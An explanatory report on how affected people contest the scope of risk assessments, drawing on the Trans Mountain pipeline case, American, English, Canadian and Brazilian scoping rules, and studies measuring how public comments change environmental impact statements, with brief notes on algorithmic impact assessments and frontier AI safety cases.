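# How affected people can challenge the scope of a risk assessment

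## What the scope of a risk assessment is and what counts as widening it

Governments and companies often study the harm an activity might do before they let it go ahead. The scope of such a study, called a risk assessment, is what it covers. In April 2014 Canada's National Energy Board, then the federal pipeline regulator, set the scope of its environmental assessment of the Trans Mountain expansion, a plan to lay a second oil pipeline alongside an existing one from Edmonton, Alberta, to Burnaby, next to Vancouver on the Pacific coast. The Board included the pipe, the storage tanks and the loading dock but left out the tankers. Yet the number of tankers loading at Burnaby would rise from about five a month to about 34, and up to 71 per cent of the enlarged system's capacity could leave by sea. These figures come from *Tsleil-Waututh Nation v Canada* (2018), in which the Federal Court of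 Appeal quashed the expansion's approval, partly because the assessment left out the tankers.

People who live along the tanker route are affected parties because they may bear the consequences of the shipping but do not control it. Their demand that the Board include the tankers in the assessment was a scope challenge. Widening an assessment means bringing in an excluded activity, effect, place, group or alternative, and the Board would have done this if it had agreed. The Board did study the tankers, but under a different statute, as part of its general view of the public interest, and not in the environmental assessment that federal law required.

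### Five things a scope fixes

A scope fixes the activity, its effects, the area and period, the people, and the alternatives.

Whoever sets the scope of a risk assessment has to decide where the activity ends. Trans Mountain's application described about 987 kilometres of new pipe, 13 more storage tanks and three new berths. It also described the tanker traffic and gave the project's main purpose as moving Alberta's crude oil to markets around the Pacific. But the Board defined the project as ending at the edge of the dock, which left out the tanker traffic.

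The effects are the changes that the assessor examines. For the tankers, these include underwater noise that disturbs whales, collisions with whales, exhaust, disruption to Indigenous fishing and harvesting, and oil spills. An assessor could include the tankers and still leave out the noise, so including an activity does not determine which of its effects the assessor will examine.

The Board described its assessment as covering the area "from Edmonton to Burnaby", including the terminal. The shipping route continues from there through the Salish Sea to the open ocean. The period an assessment covers matters as much as the area. The Board expected the noise to last as long as the tankers ran, and thought that parts of the coast might need a decade or more to recover from a worst-case spill. An assessment that covered only construction would miss both. Baseline studies, which record conditions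 before a project starts, also need a suitable area and period. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says in its guidance note *Good practice scoping in impact assessment* that these studies should cover enough ground and time to capture seasonal and regional variation.

The area an assessment covers often determines which people it covers. About 18 kilometres of the pipeline's right-of-way and about 45 kilometres of the shipping route cross the territory that the Tsleil-Waututh Nation claims. An assessor who leaves out the tankers considers the Tsleil-Waututh as neighbours of a pipeline and a dock, but not as people who live and fish beside a shipping lane.

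Alternatives are the other ways of doing the same thing. If the Board had counted the tankers as part of the project, the statute would have required it to consider other feasible ways of carrying out the project, which the court noted would include other shipping routes. In this case, a single choice about the activity also determined the other four dimensions. In other cases, a challenger may need to win on each dimension separately.

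### Where three kinds of assessment set their scope

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely environmental effects, made before anyone approves the project. *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice*, issued by the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) in 1999, sets out the usual order of work. Officials first decide whether the project needs an EIA. Scoping then identifies the issues likely to matter and fixes the terms of reference, the instructions for what the assessment must examine. The assessors compare alternatives, predict effects, propose ways to reduce them, and judge how significant the remaining harm is. They write this up in a report, called an environmental impact statement (EIS) in the United States, which reviewers check before the authority decides. Because reviewers check the report against the terms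 of reference, a gap in those terms can pass review, which favours whoever wrote them. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees American environmental review, advises in its *Scoping Guidance* (1981) that agencies may still have to change the scope later if a new issue surfaces, however thorough the scoping was.

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) does similar work for automated systems that make or support decisions about people. Canada's federal government uses a compulsory questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, and the scored answers determine the system's impact level. The department that wants the system fills in the form and must release the result, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page. *Text changes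 to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the form's 13 fixed sections, which run from project details to privacy and include one on consultations. Officials set most of the scope when they wrote the questions, because an effect that no question covers adds nothing to the score. The department makes a smaller scoping choice when it describes where its system begins and ends. Someone who wants to widen a Canadian AIA can therefore try to change the form or the department's answers, and different officials control each.

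A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for regulators for decades, and developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write them too. The developer starts from a top claim, for instance that a model with certain safeguards switched on will not give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. It splits that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence such as test results, so that a reviewer can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the top claim. The scope consists of the system, use and setting named in the top claim, and the harms the developer sets out to rule out. The developer doesn't have to provide evidence about harms that no claim mentions. Setting the scope is hard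 for frontier models, even when developers act in good faith. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved how to set boundaries for systems that other firms adapt, reuse in new sectors and build into long supply chains.

Every assessment has to limit what it considers. In *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* (2005), the social scientist Werner Ulrich calls the choice of limits a boundary judgment and points out that it determines which facts and values count as relevant. He argues that no method can prove one boundary right, and that experts and ordinary people "meet as equals" on this matter because an expert's claims rest on boundary judgments as much as anyone's do. The choice then becomes a question of legitimacy, which only a fair decision process can settle.

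That gives affected parties a claim to be heard on scope, but it does not make their preferred boundary the better one, and there is a respectable case for narrow assessments. Peter Mulvihill (2017), who teaches environmental assessment at York University in Toronto, recalls that in the first decade of EIA, assessors studied "everything under the sun", often inconclusively, and gave decision-makers huge reports that did not inform them. Scoping was introduced to fix this. In his account, it has since mainly narrowed assessments, sometimes because regulators wrote tight terms of reference before the public had any say. Anyone who asks for a wider scope is therefore working against scoping's original purpose.

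### Why scope decides results

Assessors judge significance late in an EIA, so an effect excluded at scoping cannot count as significant, however bad it is. Trans Mountain is an unusually clear example because the Board examined the excluded effects anyway. It found that the tankers would probably do significant harm to the endangered southern resident killer whales and to the Indigenous cultural practices connected with them. In the same report, it concluded that the project was not likely to cause significant adverse environmental effects. It could conclude this because it had defined the project to exclude the tankers, and the Federal Court of Appeal traced the favourable conclusion to that definition. The definition can also affect legal duties. Canada's Species at Risk Act requires measures to lessen a project's harm to protected species, and the Board had reasoned that this duty did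 not extend to ships outside the project.

Usually nobody studies the effects that the scope leaves out, so the report seems complete to anyone who doesn't already know about them. This is one practical reason to expect useful scope challenges from people who live with the activity.

### What is and is not a scope challenge

Someone who disputes a finding accepts that the topic belongs in the assessment but argues that the assessors got it wrong. For example, the Board accepted evidence that a tanker was unlikely to strike a killer whale. A biologist with better collision records could contest that estimate without challenging the scope. Litigants tend to raise all their complaints together, and the Trans Mountain applicants also complained that the Board had denied them oral cross-examination and had failed to assess the risks to Burnaby. The court rejected most of the complaints about process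 and findings and upheld the one about scope. The remedies also differ, since better evidence may correct a finding, but a missing subject requires a new study.

An appeal against an individual decision is even further from widening the scope of an assessment. If an automated system refuses someone a benefit and an official grants it on appeal, that person is better off, but the assessment still has the same omissions and the next applicant faces the same system. A series of successful appeals might reveal an effect that the assessors overlooked, but someone would still have to get it added to the assessment.

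It is unclear whether an effect is within scope when an assessor names it but barely studies it. Ulrich would call this an exclusion, because people who acknowledge a consideration but don't properly take it into account have in practice left it out. When judging whether a challenge worked, it is better to distinguish naming an effect from studying it, because officials can quickly add a topic to a list and may never study it.

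### Four questions about any mechanism

Public hearings, lawsuits, questionnaires and citizen panels all offer some way to contest a scope. The same four questions apply to each of them:

1. Did affected parties raise the exclusion?
2. Did a binding document, such as the terms of reference, then change because of them?
3. Did the assessors analyse the added matter?
4. Did the decision change?

The answers to these questions can differ, as they did at Trans Mountain before the 2018 judgment. The Tsleil-Waututh objected to the exclusion of the tankers and took it to court while the Board's process was still running, but the Board's scoping decision stood. The Board analysed the tankers under the other statute, and in November 2016 the federal cabinet approved the pipeline. An observer who asked only whether affected people had spoken up, or only whether anyone had studied the tankers, would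 have recorded a success. The size of a hearing doesn't show whether the scope was widened either. The Board admitted 400 interveners and 1,250 commentators to this one on the same day it fixed the scope.

The hardest part is telling whether residents caused a change in scope. Even if a topic is added to the terms of reference after residents ask for it, agency staff or another department may have already decided to include it. The Council on Environmental Quality recommended scoping partly because it brings out early the problems people would have raised anyway. If that is right, many apparent widenings only mean that a topic was included sooner than it would have been.

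An EIA informs a decision but does not dictate it, so the decision may not follow the analysis. A minister can read a full and alarming chapter on tankers and still approve the pipeline, perhaps with new conditions. A government can also drop a project because the oil price fell, whatever the assessment covered. Some challenges succeed without widening the final document. The Council reported that scoping fairly often exposed a serious problem while a proposal was still taking shape, early enough for its backers to fix it. The final document may then leave out the harm people objected to because it is no longer part of the plan.

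### What different kinds of evidence can show

Rules and official guidance establish who may speak, when, and what an assessor must consider in reply, but they are weak evidence of what happens in practice. The abstract of *Scoping in environmental impact assessment*, a journal article based on qualitative research, describes practice as falling well short of the ideals and attributes this partly to a conflict between precaution and the wish for efficient decisions.

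Studies that trace public comments into finished environmental statements are closer to practice. Researchers compare what people asked for with what the agency later wrote, across many projects, to estimate how often the text changed. These counts reveal little about why an agency made a change, and even less about whether the decision changed. Case histories can address both questions because, with enough letters, transcripts and drafts, a historian can follow one demand from a community meeting to a cabinet decision and weigh rival explanations. But historians pick memorable cases, which are a poor guide to ordinary inquiries.

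Court judgments are good evidence on the first two questions, because a judge names the party who complained and rules on whether the exclusion was lawful. However, they cover only disputes brought by someone who had the money and the legal right to sue (standing). A judge who sends an assessment back does not usually decide what happens after the new one, so evidence of that has to come from other records.

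For automated systems, published AIAs show how departments answered the questions and whether they report consulting anyone. Trials in which members of the public help assess AI risks can show whether lay participants name harms that specialists left out, which would be evidence that the first step is possible. These trials cannot answer the remaining questions unless a developer or regulator has agreed to act on the results, because otherwise no binding document depends on them. There is least evidence for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues find that many risk frameworks recommend involving affected people in scoping, but that systematic methods for doing so remain limited or little used. Company policies and regulators' texts can show who has the power to set the scope of a frontier assessment. For now, how a challenge to that scope would fare must mostly be inferred from the evidence on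 pipelines, courts and questionnaires.

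## Environmental scoping rules and how officials apply them

Scoping rules determine who is told about an assessment before officials set its scope, and who may comment on it. Mulvihill describes scoping practice as ranging from closed to open. Closed scoping narrows the questions and alternatives an assessment may consider and limits or prevents public input. Open scoping starts early and gathers views from many kinds of people, which sometimes changes how everyone understands the problem. The United States adopted open scoping by regulation in 1978 but has now repealed that regulation. English law leaves scoping to the developer, the planning authority and a few public bodies, while Canadian law involves the public first.

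### The American rules of 1978

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before they take a major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1977 President Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to write regulations for these statements that would bind every agency, and the Council issued them in November 1978. Section 1501.7 required "an early and open process" for setting the scope, which worked as follows:

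1. The lead agency published a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before scoping began.
2. It invited other agencies, state and local governments, affected tribes, the applicant and any other interested people to take part, including likely opponents.
3. It identified the significant issues, which the statement would analyse in depth.
4. It eliminated minor issues from detailed study and explained briefly why they did not matter.

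The agency also divided up the writing, listed related reviews and planned a timetable. It could hold a public meeting, but the regulations did not require one. Residents could therefore count on a notice and a chance to comment, but the agency alone decided what the statement would contain.

The fourth step reflected the original aim of scoping, which was to shorten assessments. In his order, Carter called for less paperwork and less "extraneous background data" (quoted in Council on Environmental Quality, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026).

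### What the Council found when it checked

In 1980 the Council on Environmental Quality investigated how well scoping was working. It surveyed federal agencies, commissioned a study of their methods, ran a two-day workshop in Atlanta and met officials in all ten federal regions. It published the results as advice in a 1981 memo. The Council explained that agencies had always planned what their environmental impact statements would cover, but too often they had finished choosing the issues and alternatives "outside of public view".

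The Council opened up the process for mostly practical reasons. People who knew a site or had read a relevant study might come forward. The first draft would cover the issues that mattered, so the agency would have less to rewrite and would face fewer lawsuits. In return, the public had to speak early, and the Council warned that anyone who held back an issue they could reasonably have raised during scoping would struggle to win on it later, including in court. This is reasonable for an organised group that reads official notices, but unfair to people who learn about a project late.

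Many people learned about scoping late. The Council admitted that the Federal Register was of little use for reaching residents near a particular site. One agency avoided contacting people directly because its staff feared accusations of favouritism if they missed someone. It relied on press releases, which didn't work, and then had to deal with requests for extra meetings. Another agency held a closed session with fellow agencies. It let members of the public in only after reporters had covered the closure, and still did not allow them to speak or record.

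Participants also made requests that the staff could not use. They asked for a study of "cultural impacts" without saying which ones, or named a cause, such as oil and gas development, but not the effects that worried them. The staff then had to guess what the comment meant. The Council advised naming the specific effect, which takes some technical knowledge or help from someone who has it.

Once the comments were in, the Council wanted agencies to address every issue that participants had treated as a priority, either with a full analysis or with a short explanation of why the issue was not significant. An agency could therefore follow the advice completely and still dismiss a demand in a paragraph. The Council also insisted that a meeting could not "vote" a minor matter into a major one. Agencies complained that scoping did not save the promised time because the public raised so many minor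 matters, and the Council agreed that adding issues was always easier than removing them.

In one case in the memo, an agency planning a railway line invited representatives of interested groups to design routes. Its staff explained the engineering limits and the criteria, such as sparing good farmland and wildlife habitat. The groups produced five routes and ranked them. Two participants even backed routes across their own land because those routes seemed less harmful overall. The agency added the top two routes to the alternatives in its environmental impact statement. But it did not let the groups apply the same criteria to the routes that it and the applicant had proposed, and the applicant's route was chosen.

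The memo contains a good deal of practical detail but doesn't report how many agencies changed a scope in response to a comment. The Council said that early suggestions worked "to a surprising degree", but it had written the regulations and wanted agencies to embrace them, which is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat. Its account of the failures is more credible because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

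### What remains of public scoping in the United States

The government-wide rules depended on President Carter's order. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and told the Council to propose rescinding the regulations. That February, the Council issued an interim rule repealing them, which took effect in April, and it made the repeal final on 8 January 2026. The government's NEPA website now marks the scoping memo by the Council on Environmental Quality (1981) as withdrawn.

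The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,385 submissions on the interim rule, of which about 90,123 were form letters from organised campaigns and about 457 were unique comments. It then adopted the rule without changes, reasoning that, with Carter's order gone, it had no legal authority to keep the regulations, so no argument about their merits could affect the result. When some people suggested what individual agencies should put in their own procedures, the Council answered that this was beyond the scope of the rulemaking.

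Congress added a smaller duty to NEPA itself in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. Agencies must now request public comment on alternatives, impacts and relevant information or studies in each notice of intent to prepare an environmental impact statement. A president cannot remove this requirement by executive order. But it does not require meetings or specify how agencies must treat the comments, and it does not cover the shorter environmental assessments that agencies write when they expect no significant effects. The same amendments limit most full statements to 150 pages, not counting appendices, and generally allow two years to finish them, so any topics that residents add must fit within those limits.

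Most of the detailed rules are now in each agency's own procedures. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately*, last updated in April 2026, finds that the new procedures generally offer fewer opportunities for public comment and make publishing a draft impact statement optional. They also limit the types of effects that agencies must analyse and bar agencies from conducting new research to complete a review. The bar on research could matter a great deal for scope challenges. Residents often raise an effect because nobody has studied it, and an agency that cannot commission a study can do little more than mention the effect.

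The Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, is one of several agencies that replaced most or all of their binding rules with guidance. Its final rule of 24 February 2026 rescinded more than 80 per cent of its NEPA regulations, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. The rule also removed the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts. Interior now keeps most of its procedures in a handbook on its website. The department had put an interim version of the rule into force in July 2025 and finalised it with minimal changes, so most of the changes were already in effect.

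The Agriculture Department, whose Forest Service runs the national forests, also narrowed its rules in July 2025 and finalised them on 3 April 2026. But it kept its updated procedures in the regulation itself, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes. People contesting the scope of a review in a national forest can therefore still cite a published regulation, while those contesting an Interior review must rely largely on guidance, which is easier for an agency to rewrite and harder for a challenger to enforce. Litigation has also become less promising in general, because the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer substantially to agencies' choices under NEPA.

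### Scoping in England and Canada

In England, the developer decides whether to have a formal scoping stage. Under *The Town and Country Planning (Environmental Impact Assessment) Regulations 2017*, as originally made, a developer may ask the local planning authority for a scoping opinion, which is a written statement of what the environmental report should cover and in how much detail. The request must include a plan of the land, a description of the development and an explanation of its likely significant effects, so the discussion starts from the developer's own account of the harm.

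The authority normally has five weeks to answer. It must first consult the "consultation bodies", which will typically include the Environment Agency, Natural England and Historic England, according to the Council of the Isles of Scilly's *Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA)*. These public bodies are responsible for pollution and flooding, nature, and historic places respectively. The authority must also consider the developer's information, the characteristics of the development and the environmental features it is likely to affect. The regulation neither requires nor forbids consulting residents. The authority may ask the developer for more information after issuing its opinion, so a resident who spots an omission later can still try to persuade the authority to request the missing information.

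Major infrastructure, such as power stations, follows a separate procedure that also doesn't invite the public to comment on scoping. According to the Planning Inspectorate's *The Planning Act 2008* (2018), only the consultation bodies were invited to comment on a scoping request. They had 28 days to reply, and the Inspectorate did not consider late responses. Members of the public had to wait until the developer consulted the community on preliminary environmental information. The Inspectorate advised anyone who had seen a protected species on the site to tell the local authority, which could raise it during scoping. Local knowledge could reach the scoping opinion this way if an official chose to pass it on.

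The final environmental statement for such a project had to be "based on" the most recent scoping opinion, provided the project remained materially the same, so the opinion was valuable to anyone who could influence it. By the time residents saw the preliminary information, the developer had a legal reason to stay within the existing scope.

Canada's Impact Assessment Act of 2019 reverses this order. A company files an initial description of its project, and the Impact Assessment Agency, a federal body, publishes it and must invite public comment. The Agency also offers to consult the provinces and any Indigenous groups that the project may affect. It then publishes a summary of the issues it considers relevant, including issues the public raised, and the company has to explain how it intends to address them. If the Agency decides the project needs an assessment, it gives the company guidelines,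 tailored to the project, on what to study. The Act allows 180 days for this planning phase.

Under an earlier statute, the Trans Mountain interveners gained that status only on the day the Board fixed the scope. The 2019 Act gives people something to comment on before the guidelines exist. The published summary lets them check whether the Agency took up their point, though the Agency still decides which issues are relevant.

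Parliament amended the Act in June 2024, after the Supreme Court of Canada had found that much of it intruded on provincial powers. The Agency must still invite comments during planning, but the Act now focuses on adverse effects that are within federal jurisdiction and more than negligible. The Agency can require an assessment only if it is satisfied that a project may cause such effects or other adverse effects tied to a federal decision. Residents whose concerns fall only under provincial jurisdiction may therefore be able to comment during planning but unable to trigger a federal assessment.

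### Why British officials kept the public out

A rule that permits consultation is a poor guide to whether officials will consult the public. Tim Snell, a planning consultant, and Richard Cowell of Cardiff University asked practitioners about this for *Scoping in environmental impact assessment* (2006). They held eight in-depth interviews between August 2003 and March 2004, and also used 19 questionnaires that another researcher had collected in August 2004, with a response rate of 26 per cent. Of the 27 respondents, 18 were environmental consultants, who mostly work for developers, and nine worked for local planning authorities.

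None of the 27 thought it important to consult the public during scoping, and most thought it neither desirable nor practical. Many said it was too early because the proposal was not yet fixed. One planning officer said early consultation created needless anxiety and gave community groups time to organise opposition. Others expected residents to misunderstand the exercise and simply object to the project, or to disagree with the experts about which effects were significant.

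The point about timing has some merit. The Council on Environmental Quality had also warned that people cannot comment usefully before an agency can describe its proposal. But as Snell and Cowell point out, keeping residents out until the design is settled also protects the developer's freedom to settle it alone. Residents' different idea of what is significant is a reason to ask them, because the scope has to determine what is significant.

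Many officials were themselves confused about scoping, which makes the claim that residents would be confused even weaker. One planning officer, told to produce a scoping opinion, searched the official guidance and found no example of a good one. Snell and Cowell also approached six regional offices of two prominent public bodies with a formal role in scoping. Only one agreed to help with the research, and the others said they lacked the expertise. Consultants and planning officers complained that such bodies sent bland or late replies. The expert discussion favoured over public involvement often barely took place.

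These closed procedures did not produce short assessments. One consultant described sending a planning authority a table of the topics the developer proposed to study or leave out, with reasons. The authority moved every tick from the "scoped-out" column to the "scoped-in" column and returned the table as its formal opinion. Respondents put this down to fear of lawsuits. A court might quash the planning permission if an objector showed that the assessment had missed something the regulations required. The developer could then lose the whole project, while the authority lost nothing by asking for an unnecessary topic to be studied.

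Fear of litigation mostly led practitioners to protect themselves with standard lists of topics drawn from regulations, guidelines and planning policy. One consultant spoke of a usual list of about ten, including noise, air quality and landscape. Practitioners tended to leave out climate change and the risk of accidents, even though respondents recognised that these mattered. Clients did not want to pay to study harms with no obvious link to their site, or harms that other developments also contributed to. The assessment would probably have already covered a common complaint, such as traffic noise, but the fear of litigation would have done very little for residents worried about an unusual or cumulative effect.

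Snell and Cowell had only 27 respondents, so they could explain how practitioners reasoned but not how common each practice was. In *Screening and Scoping in Environmental Impact Assessment, 1999-2002*, Becker and Wood (2004) of Oxford Brookes University report a postal survey that approached all local planning authorities, consultants and official consultees in England and Wales. Snell and Cowell cite figures from a 2003 report by the same researchers, in which only 4 per cent of official consultees, 15 per cent of planning authorities and a third of consultancies reported using public consultation at the scoping stage. This consultation rarely had a substantial effect on the scope. About 8 per cent of planning authorities did not consult the Environment Agency, although the regulations required it.

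*EIA scoping in England and Wales* (Wood, Glasson and Becker, 2006) examined how practitioners approached scoping and judged significance, what influence consultation had, and what held practitioners back. It also treated scoping as a weak and poorly understood part of environmental assessment. *Is EIA scoping in England effective?*, from IEMA, a professional body for environmental practitioners, summarises later research, which found that scoping identified potential impacts well but rarely focused the assessment on the significant ones. This is consistent with officials adding topics for safety and seldom removing them.

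Interviews and surveys of this kind are good evidence of how officials justify what they do, but much weaker evidence of whether public comments influence the scope. Practitioners who say that comments rarely changed a scope are judging decisions they took part in. A planning officer may honestly not remember whether noise at a school was already on the list when a parent raised it. Snell and Cowell also didn't interview any residents, who might have described demands that never reached a file. Comparing the drafts on file from before and after a comment would provide better evidence.

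### Ten projects in Brazil

In *Advancing scoping practice in environmental impact assessment*, Borioni, Gallardo and Sánchez (2017) studied ten projects that Ibama, Brazil's federal environmental agency, had approved, including dams, pipelines, a railway and a port terminal. They read the terms of reference, records of meetings and hearings, internal memos and technical reviews. Borioni, who worked at Ibama, also interviewed 12 of its senior staff. Her job gave her good access, but colleagues may have been guarded with her or may have shared her assumptions.

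Ibama's written procedure, issued in 2008, resembled the English one. The developer drafted the terms of reference and discussed them with Ibama. Ibama could then send the draft to other public agencies before issuing the final version. The procedure did not require public participation, and nine of the ten projects had none at the scoping stage.

Borioni and colleagues scored ten sets of terms of reference on eight subjects to see whether they addressed the particular project or repeated a template. Each subject scored from zero for generic text to three for fully tailored text, so the maximum was 24. The highest score was six, and two projects scored zero. None of the sets specified which alternatives the developer had to study. Most asked for long descriptions of existing conditions, often with no stated link to any harm the project might do. As in Britain, officials acted partly out of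 fear, since Brazilian prosecutors can bring criminal charges against officials they believe helped a developer obtain a licence.

Yet Ibama's staff held quite different views from the British respondents. Eight of the 12 said that public participation could reveal impacts that would otherwise go unnoticed, but their agency left the public out almost as consistently as British planning authorities did. This suggests that the absence of a duty to consult, together with the staff's inexperience and lack of guidance, mattered more than individual officials' views of the public.

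The exception was Belo Monte, a huge and bitterly disputed dam in the Amazon. Its scoping process included workshops with affected people, a forum on energy policy and a broad search for possible impacts. Belo Monte also had the highest score of the ten, but this does not establish that participation helped. Borioni and colleagues found no evidence in the files that the public's contributions had influenced the terms of reference, though the files might be incomplete. Many other federal and state agencies also took part, and such a controversial project would have attracted closer attention from officials anyway.

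The port terminal gives clearer evidence of influence, although it came later in the process. Ibama had set the terms of reference without consulting the public, and the developer's impact statement left out issues that concerned local communities. Those issues came up at the public hearing on the finished statement, and Ibama then told the developer to supply more information. The review took 20 months, largely because the developer had to add detailed data on existing conditions. Local people had widened the assessment, but only after scoping was over, when this was slow and expensive. Ibama later approved the terminal, but Borioni and colleagues had selected only approved projects for their study.

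## Studies that trace public comments into environmental statements

Until 2025, federal rules required American agencies to publish a draft environmental impact statement, take comments on it, typically for 45 days, and then publish a final version with responses to the comments. Researchers can compare the two versions to look for what the public changed. Two teams have studied the effect of comments on these statements, but they measured different things and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that the final statements had almost the same emphasis as the drafts, while the other found that comments had led to substantive changes in most cases. Neither team directly counted how often a comment widened an assessment.

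### Counting sentences by topic

Ulibarri, Scott and Pérez Figueroa (2019), in *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?*, studied water and energy projects in California, including dams, solar farms and power lines. They identified 47 projects with final statements issued between 2012 and 2017, and could get all the documents they needed for 27. They expected more comments in California than in states that rely on the federal law alone, because California has its own environmental review law that also provides for public participation, and this makes the state a good place to look for an effect.

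Each project supplied a draft, a set of comments and a final statement, which made 81 documents in all. The researchers then worked as follows:

1. They removed the appendices and reference lists. The remaining text had a median length of 475 pages in the drafts and 520 in the final statements.
2. They chose seven topics: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, aesthetics, socio-cultural matters and climate change. For each topic they listed typical phrases, such as "stormwater" for water and "environmental justice" for socio-cultural matters.
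3. They searched 2.83 million sentences from the federal library of environmental statements for these phrases and took 20,000 matching sentences per topic as examples. They also collected irrelevant sentences, some from the Wikipedia articles on beer and Star Trek.
4. They trained a neural network on the examples. The network used a numerical representation of words in which words from similar contexts lie close together, so it could recognise a sentence about wildlife that contained none of the listed phrases.
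5. They ran the network on every sentence in the 81 documents. It assigned a topic if it put the probability above 50 per cent, and a sentence could have several topics or none.
6. They calculated each topic's share of the classified sentences in the draft, the comments and the final statement, and compared the three.

The comments often had a different emphasis from the drafts, and that emphasis varied a good deal between projects. The final statements still kept the drafts' emphasis. The researchers could not distinguish the average change between draft and final from zero for any of the seven topics. They described this as apparent evidence that the comment period matters little, but gave several reasons for caution.

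An agency can reverse a conclusion without changing the amount of text. For example, if commenters show that an estimate of harm to an endangered species is wrong, the agency might rewrite the finding in the same number of words. Ulibarri and colleagues found no substantial reversals in the cases they read by hand and doubted that such reversals were common.

The topics are also very broad. If a resident persuades an agency to study a fish that the draft ignored, the assessment has widened, but the new sentences are grouped with hundreds of others on biodiversity. If the agency puts the study in an appendix, this method misses it, because the researchers removed the appendices. They also expected the final statement to shift towards the topics the public cared about, but an agency has no reason to cut its air quality chapter because few people wrote about air. If it cuts nothing, a few extra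 pages on another topic barely change each topic's share of the text.

### Counting changed decisions

Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, examined 108 environmental impact statement processes spanning 22 years. They looked for changes to the alternatives, the mitigation plan (the measures meant to reduce harm) and the preferred alternative (the option the agency favours), and counted how often the agency credited public comments for the change.

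| What the agency changed | Cases with a change | Cases where the agency credited comments |
|---|---|---|
| The alternatives | 78 of 108 | 69 |
| The mitigation plan | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| The preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

The study's main result is that public comments led to substantive changes in 62 per cent of cases, but the percentages in the abstract don't fit together. The 69 changes to alternatives credited to comments are 64 per cent of 108, which is higher than the overall rate that should include them. According to the abstract, comments also led to an entirely new preferred alternative in 11 per cent of cases, but 21 out of 104 is 20 per cent. Stricter definitions might explain both gaps. The 11 per cent might cover only preferred alternatives that did not appear in the draft, for example, but the abstract does not define the terms. The counts in the table are safer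 to use than the percentages.

The counts also include changes that do not widen an assessment. Alternatives are one of the five dimensions of scope, so an agency widens its assessment when it adds a route or site it had not considered. But moving an access road in a plan it had already studied also counts as "modifying" an alternative. New mitigation usually means that the agency has found a better response to a harm it already knew about. An agency can also switch its preference to another option from its own draft without widening anything. That switch would matter a lot to the people affected, and it bears on whether the decision changed, the last of the four questions about any mechanism. The switch is still not quite final, because the agency makes its formal choice later, in a record of decision.

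Ulibarri and colleagues instead measured how much attention different effects received. Neither team's main figures measure the area or period covered, the activity's boundaries or the people considered. A demand like the one to include tankers in the Trans Mountain assessment would therefore show up only indirectly in either study.

### How both results can be right

Suppose a 400-page statement devotes 80 pages to water, and the agency responds to comments by adding a six-page alternative. Even if all six pages were about water, water's share of the pages would rise only from 20 to about 21 per cent. The agency would probably also assess the new alternative's effects on air, wildlife and other topics, so the shares would change even less. Yet the agency might choose that alternative. In the Californian sample, the median statement gained 23 pages between draft and final, enough for several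 such additions.

The second result can look too large for the opposite reason, because a count of changes depends heavily on which changes are included. An example from outside environmental review is *Public consultation changes guidance on the use of health‐care interventions*, an observational study of national medical guidance. The guidance changed after 74.3 per cent of consultations, but the category of the main recommendation changed after only 2.7 per cent. Someone could cite either number as the success rate of public consultation. Many responses concerned minor points of wording.

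Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found a similar pattern in federal regulations. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment asked for clearer language, but significantly less often when it asked for a substantive change. Agencies also wrote much more detailed replies to comments about a rule's legal basis, yet rarely changed the policy in response. A long reply is therefore weak evidence that a comment had any effect. Stava's team tried to count only substantive changes to environmental decisions, so their 62 per cent should not consist mainly of corrected wording. Someone challenging the scope of an assessment would still want to know how many of those changes added something new.

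A comparison of draft and final also misses changes made during scoping. If the draft already includes what residents asked for, they have little left to add, and the researcher records no change even though the residents succeeded. Ulibarri and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and add that experienced officials and consultants often know what the main groups will say and may write the draft accordingly. People then influence the document through comments they made on earlier projects, or that officials merely expect, and this influence is almost impossible to trace.

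Scoping can also narrow the choices. Ulibarri and colleagues often found statements that mentioned ten or more alternatives considered during scoping, while the draft analysed only a few. Some drafts compared only doing nothing, the proposal and a slightly modified version of the proposal. Even when a draft included more, they thought it was clear that only one or two were serious options. If a resident's preferred site were dropped during scoping, the draft would not compare it with the proposal.

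### Whether the comments caused the changes

Stava and colleagues' figures on causes come from agencies' own accounts of their decisions. For mitigation plans and preferred alternatives, agencies credited public comments in all 66 instances of change. This is surprising, because many other things can change a project over the same months. The applicant may find a cheaper design, for example, or another agency may threaten to refuse a permit. An agency that was already planning a change has more reason to credit the public than to record a cause such as a cut in the applicant's budget, because crediting the public makes the process look responsive and may help if someone sues.

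In nine of the 78 cases with changed alternatives, though, the agencies did not credit comments, so the attribution is at least not automatic. An agency's explanation is also useful when it points to a specific comment that other people can check. These statements therefore have some value as evidence, but the 62 per cent is better read as the share of cases in which agencies said that comments mattered than as the share in which comments did matter.

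Stava, Emerson and colleagues wrote in a newspaper opinion piece that they did the study to test critics' claims that public discussion wastes time and rarely changes much. They also urged readers to get involved in local projects. They clearly welcome their result, which is a reason to look closely at their definitions, though not to doubt their counts.

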